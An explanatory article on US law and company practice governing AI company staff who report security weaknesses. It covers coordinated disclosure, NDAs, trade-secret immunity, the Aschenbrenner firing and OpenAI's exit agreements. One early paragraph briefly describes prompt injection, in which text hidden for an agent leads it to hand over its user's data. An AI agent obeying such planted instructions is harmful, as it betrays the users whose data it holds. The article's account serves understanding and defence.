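# Can AI company staff report security weaknesses to outsiders?

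## What AI company staff may report, and to whom

The staff who run a company's AI systems are often the first to find security weaknesses, which are flaws or lapses that could let someone steal, alter, disrupt or misuse those systems. They can tell a manager. In the United States, whether they can also tell someone outside the company depends on what the weakness is, whom they tell and whether it breaks a law. An employee who suspects lawbreaking and tells a government official in confidence has a fair amount of legal protection. One who has found something dangerous but lawful has much less, and one who goes to a newspaper has almost none.

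Most of the people in the publicly known AI cases were safety researchers, who study how models behave and what harm they could do, and few were security engineers. Both groups work under the same kinds of contract and law, but a security engineer may know the details of an unfixed weakness that an attacker could use.

### Three kinds of weakness

The most serious kind of security weakness is one that could let someone steal model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, because whoever copies the weights has the model. The weakness might be a badly guarded storage system or an account that too many people can use, and outsiders can seldom notice it. In a hypothetical case, a security engineer at an AI company finds that a shared password opens the store of unreleased model weights. The engineer reports it internally, and two months later nobody has fixed it.

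Flaws in a released model or product are easier for outsiders to find, since anyone with an account can look for them. In prompt injection, a common example, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them, perhaps handing over its user's data. AI companies pay outsiders to report such flaws. OpenAI runs a bounty programme for them alongside an older one for conventional security bugs. Google wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that "we buy bugs, not silence", though it made payment conditional on having time to fix the flaw.

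AI companies also learn of flaws in other organisations' software, which their models now find in large numbers. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, and the company had reported 5,087 of them to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. As far as the company knew, the maintainers had patched 629. An employee with access to the full list would have details of more than 4,000 reported flaws with no known fix, though some of the reports may be false alarms.

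An AI company has little reason to hide a flaw in someone else's code, so it usually agrees with an employee who wants the flaw fixed. Confidentiality can still get in the way. Tech Brew reported that Anthropic's partners had asked for agreements that kept them from sharing flaws they found using its Mythos model, and that Anthropic later loosened those agreements. The shared password creates a sharper conflict because it embarrasses the company and only the company can fix it.

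### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

For flaws in products, the software industry has a settled routine, coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder first tells the party that can fix the flaw, and tells the public only after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC, in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, divides the routine into six phases. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps to coordinate such cases.)

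1. Discovery: a finder comes across the flaw.
2. Reporting: the finder, or someone acting for the finder, sends the details to the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the product. If necessary, the report goes to a neutral coordinator.
3. Validation and prioritisation: the vendor checks the report and ranks it against other work.
4. Remediation: the vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch.
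5. Public awareness: the vendor, finder or coordinator publishes an advisory.
6. Deployment: the organisations that run the software install the fix.

The public is told late in this sequence because disclosing a flaw before a fix is available can help attackers. The deadline prevents the vendor from using that risk to delay disclosure indefinitely. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a default of 90 days for flaws that the company reports before 1 January 2027. For later reports, Anthropic aims to share details with defenders once a patch appears, or after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, whichever comes first. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timetable,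 but OpenAI reserves the right to publish without consent when a vendor seems unlikely to act.

Governments also support coordinated disclosure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a guide with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The agencies advise companies to reply promptly to anyone who reports a flaw, for instance within two or three business days, and to promise not to sue good-faith researchers. They also advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements. They point out that long periods of secrecy do not necessarily reduce risk, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently.

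The routine in that guide depends on the finder being an external researcher, because the vendor knows that an outsider can publish when the deadline passes. An employee who finds a flaw in the employer's own systems works for the vendor, so no deadline applies, and a contract usually forbids publication. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which tells outsiders how to report flaws in the company's systems, covers only internet-facing systems and excludes "compromises involving an insider". Anthropic kept the exclusion in the public bounty rules it issued in May 2026. The company also asks outsiders to tell nobody else until it has given written notice, but it says that it supports their right to publish and wants only to agree on the timing. An outsider who ignores the request risks losing the company's promise not to take legal action, while an employee who tells outsiders about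 a flaw risks losing their job.

Under Anthropic's 2027 timetable for other people's software, a vendor that did nothing about a critical flaw for two months would be well past its deadline. The hypothetical engineer has no such deadline to rely on. Publication would do little good, since customers have no patch to install and a public account of the password would mainly tell thieves where to look. The engineer needs to report to someone who can make the company act.

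### What restrains an employee

Technology companies often require staff to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to share the company's confidential information. If the engineer describes the password to an outsider, the company can sue for breach of contract. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that US law generally lets competent adults sign away their rights unless the contract offends an important public policy. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower on that ground. But nobody can be sure of the ruling beforehand, and a lawsuit is costly even for the person who wins it. Some companies may write very broad terms as a precaution, without meaning to silence anyone.

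A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the organisation, even using public facts. If the engineer resigns and writes, without details, that the company is careless about security, the statement might breach the clause even if it reveals nothing confidential. Labour law sets some limits on these clauses. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, an advocacy group's guide for AI staff, cites *McLaren Macomb*, in which the National Labor Relations Board ruled against a Michigan hospital that had offered departing workers severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The Board was concerned with employees' right to discuss their working conditions, which is not closely related to the protection of model weights. Encode warns that such cases do not give anyone a blanket licence to ignore an NDA.

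Trade secret law can apply even to staff who have not signed a confidentiality agreement, because a duty of secrecy may come with the job. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. The owner can ask a court to prohibit disclosure and award damages. If the disclosure was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice those damages in addition. Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, theft of trade secrets is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The prosecutor must show that the accused meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. A warning to a regulator is unlikely to meet these requirements. The maximum sentence rises to 15 years when the accused intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government.

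Whether a security lapse is itself a trade secret is debatable. Details of how a company stores its weights could be valuable to a rival. But the weights count as a trade secret only if the company makes reasonable efforts to protect them, and a shared password is evidence against that. A company that sued the engineer might have to defend its own security in court.

A company can dismiss an employee without going to court. Most private employment in the United States is at will, which means that the employer may end it for any reason that no law or contract forbids. Even if a judge held that an NDA could not lawfully stop an engineer from warning an official, the company could still dismiss the engineer for giving the warning unless a separate rule against retaliation applied. Retaliation here means dismissal, demotion, threats or other punishment for making a report.

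In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) gave the example of a company whose tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to defeat, publicly misstates the test results and releases the model. An employee gives the real results to a government agency in confidence. Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for doing this would have any recourse under the law of mid-2025.

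LawAI is concerned that a statute against retaliation may lose much of its effect if it does not also cancel conflicting contract terms, because staff who have signed a broad NDA may never make the report that the statute would protect.

### Protection mostly follows lawbreaking

No general federal statute protects private-sector staff who report wrongdoing. LawAI describes a patchwork of narrower protections. Some federal acts cover one industry, such as railways or food production, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers complaints about safety at work. Encode's list for AI staff also includes programmes for reporting false statements in public companies' filings, violations in commodities markets and fraud against the federal government. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which handles reports about company filings, bars companies from impeding people who want to contact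 it. None of these schemes is specifically about the security of AI systems.

State law fills part of the gap. California is home to most developers of frontier models, which are AI models among the most capable of their time. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code forbids retaliation against workers who report information, to a government agency or inside the company, that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of any law or regulation. A report that the law forbids an employer to punish is called a protected disclosure. Illinois has a wider test, which protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. In other states, a court may find that a dismissal violates a clearly established public policy, but even lawyers will often struggle to predict the outcome.

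LawAI thought the most important gap in California's statute was that its protection depended on lawbreaking. California has since passed SB 53, which protects some reports of grave risk by staff at frontier developers. Everyone else may still lack protection, because a security weakness may not break any law. The engineer would have to connect the shared password to a legal duty, for example by showing that the company had misled investors about its security or had broken a security term in a government contract. The engineer may well be unable to judge whether the company had done either, and may never have seen the contract.

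There are reasons to keep the protection narrow. If the law covered every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's weights by hiring one person who had access to them. Such a law might also protect someone who published details that helped criminals or foreign states copy a dangerous capability. Bullock and Arnold answer that law lags behind new technology. They draw a comparison with Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999, because courts took years to settle which services of that type were legal. As a compromise, LawAI suggests protecting reports of serious danger whether or not a law has been broken, but only when they go to a designated government office that can keep them secure. This seems the better rule for a weakness like the shared password, since it would get the report to someone who could act on it while keeping it from the thief.

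Enforcement of the existing rules also varies with the government in power. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise, says the federal administration has cut back whistleblower awards and enforcement in general, though it remains interested in AI. Dismissed staff can still sue under state laws such as those of California and New York without a federal agency's help.

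### The federal immunity for trade secrets

The *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* gives individuals throughout the United States immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law for certain confidential disclosures. The disclosure must be made to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney, and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers court filings made under seal, and someone who sues over retaliation may use the secret in that case on similar terms. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees.

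Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or have the contract refer to a policy document on reporting suspected violations. A company cannot recover the extra damages or its legal fees from an employee who was not given this notice.

The engineer need not prove that a violation took place, because the immunity covers reports of a "suspected" violation. It does not apply if the engineer thinks the password is dangerous but has no reason to think it illegal. The immunity removes liability only under trade secret law, so the company could still sue for breach of contract, and the Act does not prohibit dismissal. The Act also does not excuse unlawful access, so an engineer who opened the weight store without permission to prove that the password was dangerous could be liable for the intrusion.

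Courts have differed over how early in a lawsuit the immunity can protect an employee. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a 2016 Massachusetts case, lawyers for the insurance company Unum interviewed one of its directors, Timothy Loftus, about its claims practices. Later that week Loftus carried several boxes of documents and a laptop out of the office after hours. He returned the laptop but gave the documents to his own lawyer, and Unum sued. The court treated the immunity as a defence that Loftus would have to support with facts. It did not yet know what he had taken, whether all of it had gone to the lawyer or what else he planned to do with it, so it let the case continue. It also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court, destroy all copies and give nothing to third parties without its permission.

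Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, criticized the decision in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). He argued that Congress chose immunity because the cost of defending a lawsuit frightens people off, and a defence that applies only after months of litigation does not remove that cost. In his view, an employee who swears that the documents went only to a lawyer or an official, for a permitted purpose, should be free of the case unless the employer produces concrete evidence to the contrary. The court faced a real difficulty, since an employer in Unum's position cannot see what an employee has taken. But Menell's reading fits the text better, because Congress called the provision an immunity and the court's approach lets a company start a costly suit merely by questioning the employee's motives.

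Seyfarth Shaw (2018), a law firm, reported that in a later case, *Christian v. Lannett*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed trade secret claims against an employee because the disclosure had been made in confidence to attorneys investigating a suspected violation. It appeared to be the first such dismissal under the Act. Both rulings come from trial courts, which do not bind other judges. The engineer is much more likely to face a dispute over what they took if they carry the access logs home than if they describe the password to a lawyer.

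### From the manager to the press

The legal risk depends heavily on who receives the report. The table assumes an employee in the United States with an ordinary NDA.

| Recipient | Risk of a claim over secrecy | Protection against dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Very low, as the information stays inside the company | Some, in states such as California, if the report concerns lawbreaking |
| Board | Low, if the employee uses a secure channel | Some, in states such as California, if the report concerns lawbreaking |
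| Outside evaluator | High, unless the company has authorised the exchange | Usually none |
| Regulator | Low for a confidential report of a suspected violation; uncertain for a lawful danger | Some, mostly for reports of lawbreaking |
| Police | Low for a confidential report of a suspected crime | Some, mostly for reports of lawbreaking |
| Legislature | Uncertain, and higher if the employee speaks in public | Uncertain |
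| Press | High | Usually none |

The natural people to tell first are managers and directors, who can order a fix. Debevoise advises companies to deal with complaints promptly, because staff who get no answer tend to go outside. But a Justice Department program pays awards only for information about misconduct that the government does not already have, so an employee who suspects a crime has a reason to report it to the department before telling the company.

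An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that a company lets test its models or examine its practices. Its staff would immediately understand the problem with the shared password, but they are not officials and are usually not attorneys. The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" might cover a report that an evaluator passes on to an official. Neither *Unum* nor *Lannett* settled whether it does, so an employee who relied on the phrase would be taking a risk.

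No government body is an obvious place for the engineer to report a weakness. CISA has broad authority to receive information about vulnerabilities that relate to critical infrastructure, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. It is unclear whether a store of unreleased weights would qualify, and an agency's authority to receive a report does not by itself protect the sender's job. The police are better suited to handling a break-in than a report of a bad password. The immunity provision defines "employee" but not "official", so it is unclear whether legislators count. Because it requires disclosures to be made in confidence, it does not cover testimony at an open hearing. A private briefing for a member of Congress would be easier to defend.

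A reporter can put pressure on a company faster than most agencies can, but an employee who goes to a reporter gives up nearly every protection described above. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would cover reports of weaknesses that outsiders could use to steal model weights. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, accept that it would probably not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

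## OpenAI's 2023 breach and the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Early in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of how it designs its AI. OpenAI told its staff and its board but not the public. The New York Times first reported the breach on 4 July 2024, in an article that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). A month earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, had said that OpenAI dismissed him largely because he warned its board about poor security. OpenAI denies this.

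Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety and was not a security engineer, and he took his warning to the company's board rather than to outsiders. His case is still relevant because an employee who sees a colleague punished for going to the board has little reason to expect better treatment for going to a regulator.

### The break-in

The hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technology. Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the model weights were apparently safe. Researchers' conversations can still be worth stealing, since they may reveal a training method that a rival would otherwise need costly experiments to discover.

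Executives told the staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes a later statement in which OpenAI said that it had also informed the board and fixed the underlying problem. The company did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the Times's two sources, the executives saw no threat to national security because they took the hacker for a private person whom nothing linked to another country's government. The sources said that the executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

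Keeping the news from the public is fairly easy to defend, since customers whose data was safe had nothing to change. The decision not to call the FBI is harder to defend. OpenAI might have misidentified the hacker, and even a private individual can sell stolen designs to a government. The FBI was better placed to investigate both possibilities. In the executives' favour, the Times found little evidence that the AI of the time was a serious risk to national security. Even in June 2024, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the newspaper that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society.

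Everyone who attended the staff meeting knew about the breach, but about fifteen months passed before the Times reported it, and the two people who described it to the newspaper would do so only anonymously. Staff may have kept quiet because they feared for their jobs, agreed with the executives, or regarded the breach as ordinary confidential business. But the Times reported that employees feared China or another foreign adversary could steal the company's technology, and that some questioned how seriously OpenAI took security.

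### The memo to the board

In 2023, Aschenbrenner joined a new OpenAI team working on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. In June 2024, he described his dismissal to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Nearly everything the public knows about the memo comes from him.

Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later there was a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had pressed them about security.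 Human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said the HR representative also told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He admitted that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but disagreed with many of his later claims. In her quoted remarks, she did not mention the warning from human resources, and OpenAI does not seem to have given its own account of it. Patel suggested one defence, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command. Many companies expect staff to take a problem to their managers first, but by his own account Aschenbrenner had done that, since members of the leadership had the memo weeks before the board did. A board also cannot supervise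 executives properly if it hears only what they choose to pass on.

It is unclear which incident prompted him to write to the board. The Times linked his memo to the hack of early 2023. OpenAI objected, and CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023* quotes Bourgeois as saying that the company dealt with the hack and told the board about it "before he joined the company". Yet Aschenbrenner said that he had already joined OpenAI and circulated the memo when his incident took place. Either OpenAI had a second serious incident in 2023 that it has not publicly described, or one of them has the dates wrong. A footnote now in Patel's transcript explains that an item once linked at this point was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, but it does not identify the right one.

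Another former employee, William Saunders (2024), later supported the memo's general claim in written testimony to the US Senate. He said that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Saunders was describing a danger from insiders, while Aschenbrenner was worried about foreign actors, but a foreign government would have needed to recruit only one of those engineers. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT, which does not contradict Saunders because a company can invest heavily in security and still leave large gaps.

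### The document sent to outside researchers

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and the stated reason was a leak. The Information reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, and that it was unclear what either had leaked.

According to Aschenbrenner, the leak was a document he wrote in 2023 about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. He sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said that staff often shared safety ideas this way at the time, and that he had checked the document for anything sensitive. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster from the outside version, and a link to internal slides did not work for people outside the company.

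Aschenbrenner said that when he asked OpenAI what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He thought the line was harmless because the superalignment team had publicly announced a four-year planning horizon. His argument is good but not conclusive, because a public deadline for solving a research problem is different from an internal plan that expects AGI by a certain year, and a competitor might learn something from the plan. Aschenbrenner is also the main source for OpenAI's case against the document, and he had an interest in making that case look weak.

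Aschenbrenner said that a lawyer first questioned him about his views on AGI, how much security it required and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly ousted the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI then found the document, by then more than six months old, in his digital records. It accused him of being unforthcoming because he had not at first remembered whom he had sent it to. It also objected to his telling outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

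News coverage has often confused the memo with the document. Jackson wrote that Aschenbrenner said he had lost his job after raising concerns with the board, but did not mention the document. Morris (2024), citing The Information in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, wrote that OpenAI had fired him for allegedly leaking to journalists. Aschenbrenner said he had shared the document with researchers and no journalists. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* explained both matters clearly, but its headline mentions only the board. During the interview, Patel also spoke as if OpenAI had treated the message to the board as part of the leak, and Aschenbrenner corrected him.

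A company that dismisses someone for sending a confidential document to outsiders is enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule, but if it dismisses someone for telling the board about weak security, it is punishing an internal report.

### Retaliation or enforcement

Aschenbrenner recalled that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the security memo. He explained to Patel that this referred to the warning he had already received for sharing the memo. In his account, then, OpenAI was punishing him for the document, and the penalty was heavier because of the earlier warning.

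Bourgeois told the Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised "did not lead to his separation". This is partly compatible with his account. Employers often punish a second offence more severely, so OpenAI could honestly believe that it dismissed him for the document while also counting the earlier warning against him. In that case, if he received the warning for telling the board about weak security, his report to the board contributed to his dismissal.

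Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the story looked like retaliation, though he noted he had heard only one side. In *OpenAI #8* he described the investigation as a fishing expedition. He argued that if this document was the worst thing OpenAI could find in all of Aschenbrenner's communications, he had been much more careful than the typical AI company employee. The lawyer's questions also suggest that OpenAI was interested in more than a leak, since a person's opinion about the right level of security is weak evidence of whether they leaked a file.

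Some evidence also suggests that Aschenbrenner's dismissal was ordinary enforcement of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI dismissed Izmailov on similar grounds, and there are no reports that he had sent the board a memo about security. He had also spent time on the safety team, however, so his dismissal does not rule out hostility towards safety staff. Aschenbrenner's memo had urged OpenAI to guard its secrets better, and if the company took this advice, it might well have become stricter about documents sent outside.

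Joshua Achiam of OpenAI defended strict confidentiality in June 2024, when he criticised an open letter in which current and former AI staff asked for more freedom to disclose risks. In remarks that Mowshowitz quoted, he said that AI companies had let their staff warn the public about AI as much as they liked, with "just one red line" against sharing confidential information. He was not writing about Aschenbrenner, and his argument works only if a company applies the rule evenly. Aschenbrenner said that his colleagues shared ideas with outsiders all the time.

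Company politics may explain the dismissal better than the memo or the document. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. He was also one of the few employees who did not sign a staff letter against the board. He told Patel that he had pressed the leadership to keep its public commitments and had questioned its plans to work with authoritarian governments. If OpenAI dismissed him for disloyalty, the leak was a pretext, but the memo may have been only a small part of the reason. OpenAI had promoted him a few months before it dismissed him. He did not make clear whether the promotion came after the warning, but if it did, the company cannot have held the memo against him very strongly at first.

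Aschenbrenner also had reasons to present himself as having been right about security. When the interview appeared, he was launching an investment firm and publishing *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the coming of AGI and the race with China. But he admitted to Patel that he had annoyed people and that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him. He also turned down close to a million dollars in equity rather than sign the exit agreement required to receive it.

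The warning from human resources is the best evidence that OpenAI was hostile to reports about security. If it happened as Aschenbrenner described, OpenAI punished him for telling its directors that its models were poorly protected, whether or not his later dismissal was fair. The evidence about the dismissal is more mixed. The document gave OpenAI a genuine reason to discipline him, but dismissal looks harsh for a six-month-old draft with the most sensitive detail removed, and his earlier conflicts with the leadership probably contributed to the decision.

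Even if Aschenbrenner could prove that OpenAI fired him over the memo, he might not have won a lawsuit, because California law protected him only if he had reported a suspected violation of law.

### The missing evidence

Most of the facts that would settle the dispute are in OpenAI's files.

| Evidence | Would point to retaliation if | Would point to enforcement if |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI began the investigation | It began with the memo | It began with a suspected leak |
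| The written warning | It criticised him for telling the board | It criticised something else, such as how he handled secrets in the memo |
| Records of the dismissal | They cite the earlier warning | They rely on the document alone |
| The document itself | It repeated what OpenAI had already published | It revealed unpublished plans |
| Treatment of other staff who shared drafts | They kept their jobs | OpenAI disciplined them as well |

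None of this evidence appears to have become public. For *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, Goldman (2025) interviewed more than a dozen people, including Aschenbrenner's friends and former colleagues, but Aschenbrenner declined to comment. Some interviewees remembered him as politically clumsy and sometimes arrogant, which fits his admission that he had annoyed people. Several researchers said that at a holiday party he had told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Both men denied this through spokespeople, and Goldman wrote that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the dismissal.

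The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that a former safety employee and a board member who had voted to fire Altman testified in the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A director from 2023 might have seen the memo, but the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and it does not appear to have established why Aschenbrenner lost his job. That October, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers in a separate dispute. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust".

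## OpenAI's departure agreements and the complaint to the US securities regulator

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and told them that refusing could cost them equity they had already earned. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, both refused to sign. The news site Vox revealed the agreements on 17 May, and OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week. In July, anonymous whistleblowers told the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that OpenAI's contracts illegally discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities. As of early December 2026, their complaint appears to have had no public outcome.

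Former employees would normally be freer than current ones to talk about a company's weaknesses, because the company can no longer fire them. But OpenAI's departure agreements gave them a financial reason to keep quiet.

### How the agreements worked

Piper (2024), in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, wrote that OpenAI's departure agreement barred former staff from acknowledging that it existed and from criticising the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Futurism). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Equity often makes up most of an OpenAI employee's pay.

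The secrecy term helped keep the ban on criticism in place. A former employee who declined to answer a reporter's questions could not explain why, so an outsider might reasonably have assumed the person had no complaints.

Vox then obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents. A separation letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity, and in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one person asked for another two weeks to review the documents, an OpenAI representative replied that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

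After one former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It said he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can sell their equity. He would still own his stake but might never be able to sell it. OpenAI could therefore put almost the same pressure on him and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

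The founding documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity went further, letting it cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. This gave current staff reason to worry too, because an engineer dismissed for reporting a security weakness could also have lost equity earned over several years.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on 18 May and said he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox found Altman's signature on the founding documents, dated 10 April 2023, and Kwon's on the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor. Altman's signature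 does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many long documents without reading them closely. Kwon's ignorance is harder to believe, since the letter he signed contained the threat in plain language.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. He worked on governance and worried about the safety of powerful AI systems, not about hackers or thieves. When he resigned, he told colleagues he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

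He told the New York Times, in an interview republished by the NZ Herald, that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the sum at nearly $2 million. According to Vox, most people in his position signed. They did so understandably, since refusing would have meant giving up a large part of their savings to keep the right to make criticisms they might never have wanted to make.

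OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. In a memo to former employees that CNBC saw, OpenAI wrote that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed the departure agreement. Under those terms, Kokotajlo could keep his stake. The company also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and released former staff from the clauses they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees.

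The reversal made it safer to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets. The memo reportedly covered disparagement and the recruitment of colleagues but did not lift the duty of confidentiality. A former security engineer could say that OpenAI guarded its models badly, but could still face a lawsuit for explaining how. OpenAI had not promised to let everyone sell in future tender offers. It told Vox only that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

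Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage with making OpenAI back down. The timing supports this, since Altman apologised the day after Vox published its first report, before any regulator had publicly stepped in.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name.

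The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help enough, because many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four things:

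1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that trade secrets were protected.
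4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed. If none did, they thought staff should remain free to go to the public. The letter does not define "appropriately protected" trade secrets, and a company could apply that label to almost any detail of its security.

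The engineer with the shared password could follow most of this advice safely. They might tell the public that the company had left a serious weakness unfixed for two months, and give the details only to a regulator. Publishing the details as a last resort would be much riskier. The letter was better suited to safety concerns, such as a worrying test result, which outsiders can often discuss without making the danger worse. It listed inequality, misinformation and loss of control over AI among the risks, but did not mention the theft of models.

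Joshua Achiam's objection that staff should not share confidential information applies mainly to the fourth commitment. Under the other commitments, a company could keep its technical secrets but would give up much of its power to punish critics.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and that staff could already raise concerns in several ways, including an anonymous hotline. The signatories had also requested access to a regulator and an independent expert, which a company-run hotline does not provide. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns.

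Some observers were disappointed by how little the signatories revealed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the Times article. He said that Microsoft, without approval from a joint safety board, had tested in India a version of its Bing search engine that some OpenAI staff believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might have prevented them from saying more. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI that Microsoft had since reversed its denial because of Kokotajlo's account and press scrutiny (Warren and Trahan, 2024). His complaint now looks stronger than it did in June, and the public might not have heard about the test if no former employee had been willing to speak.

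### The complaint to the SEC

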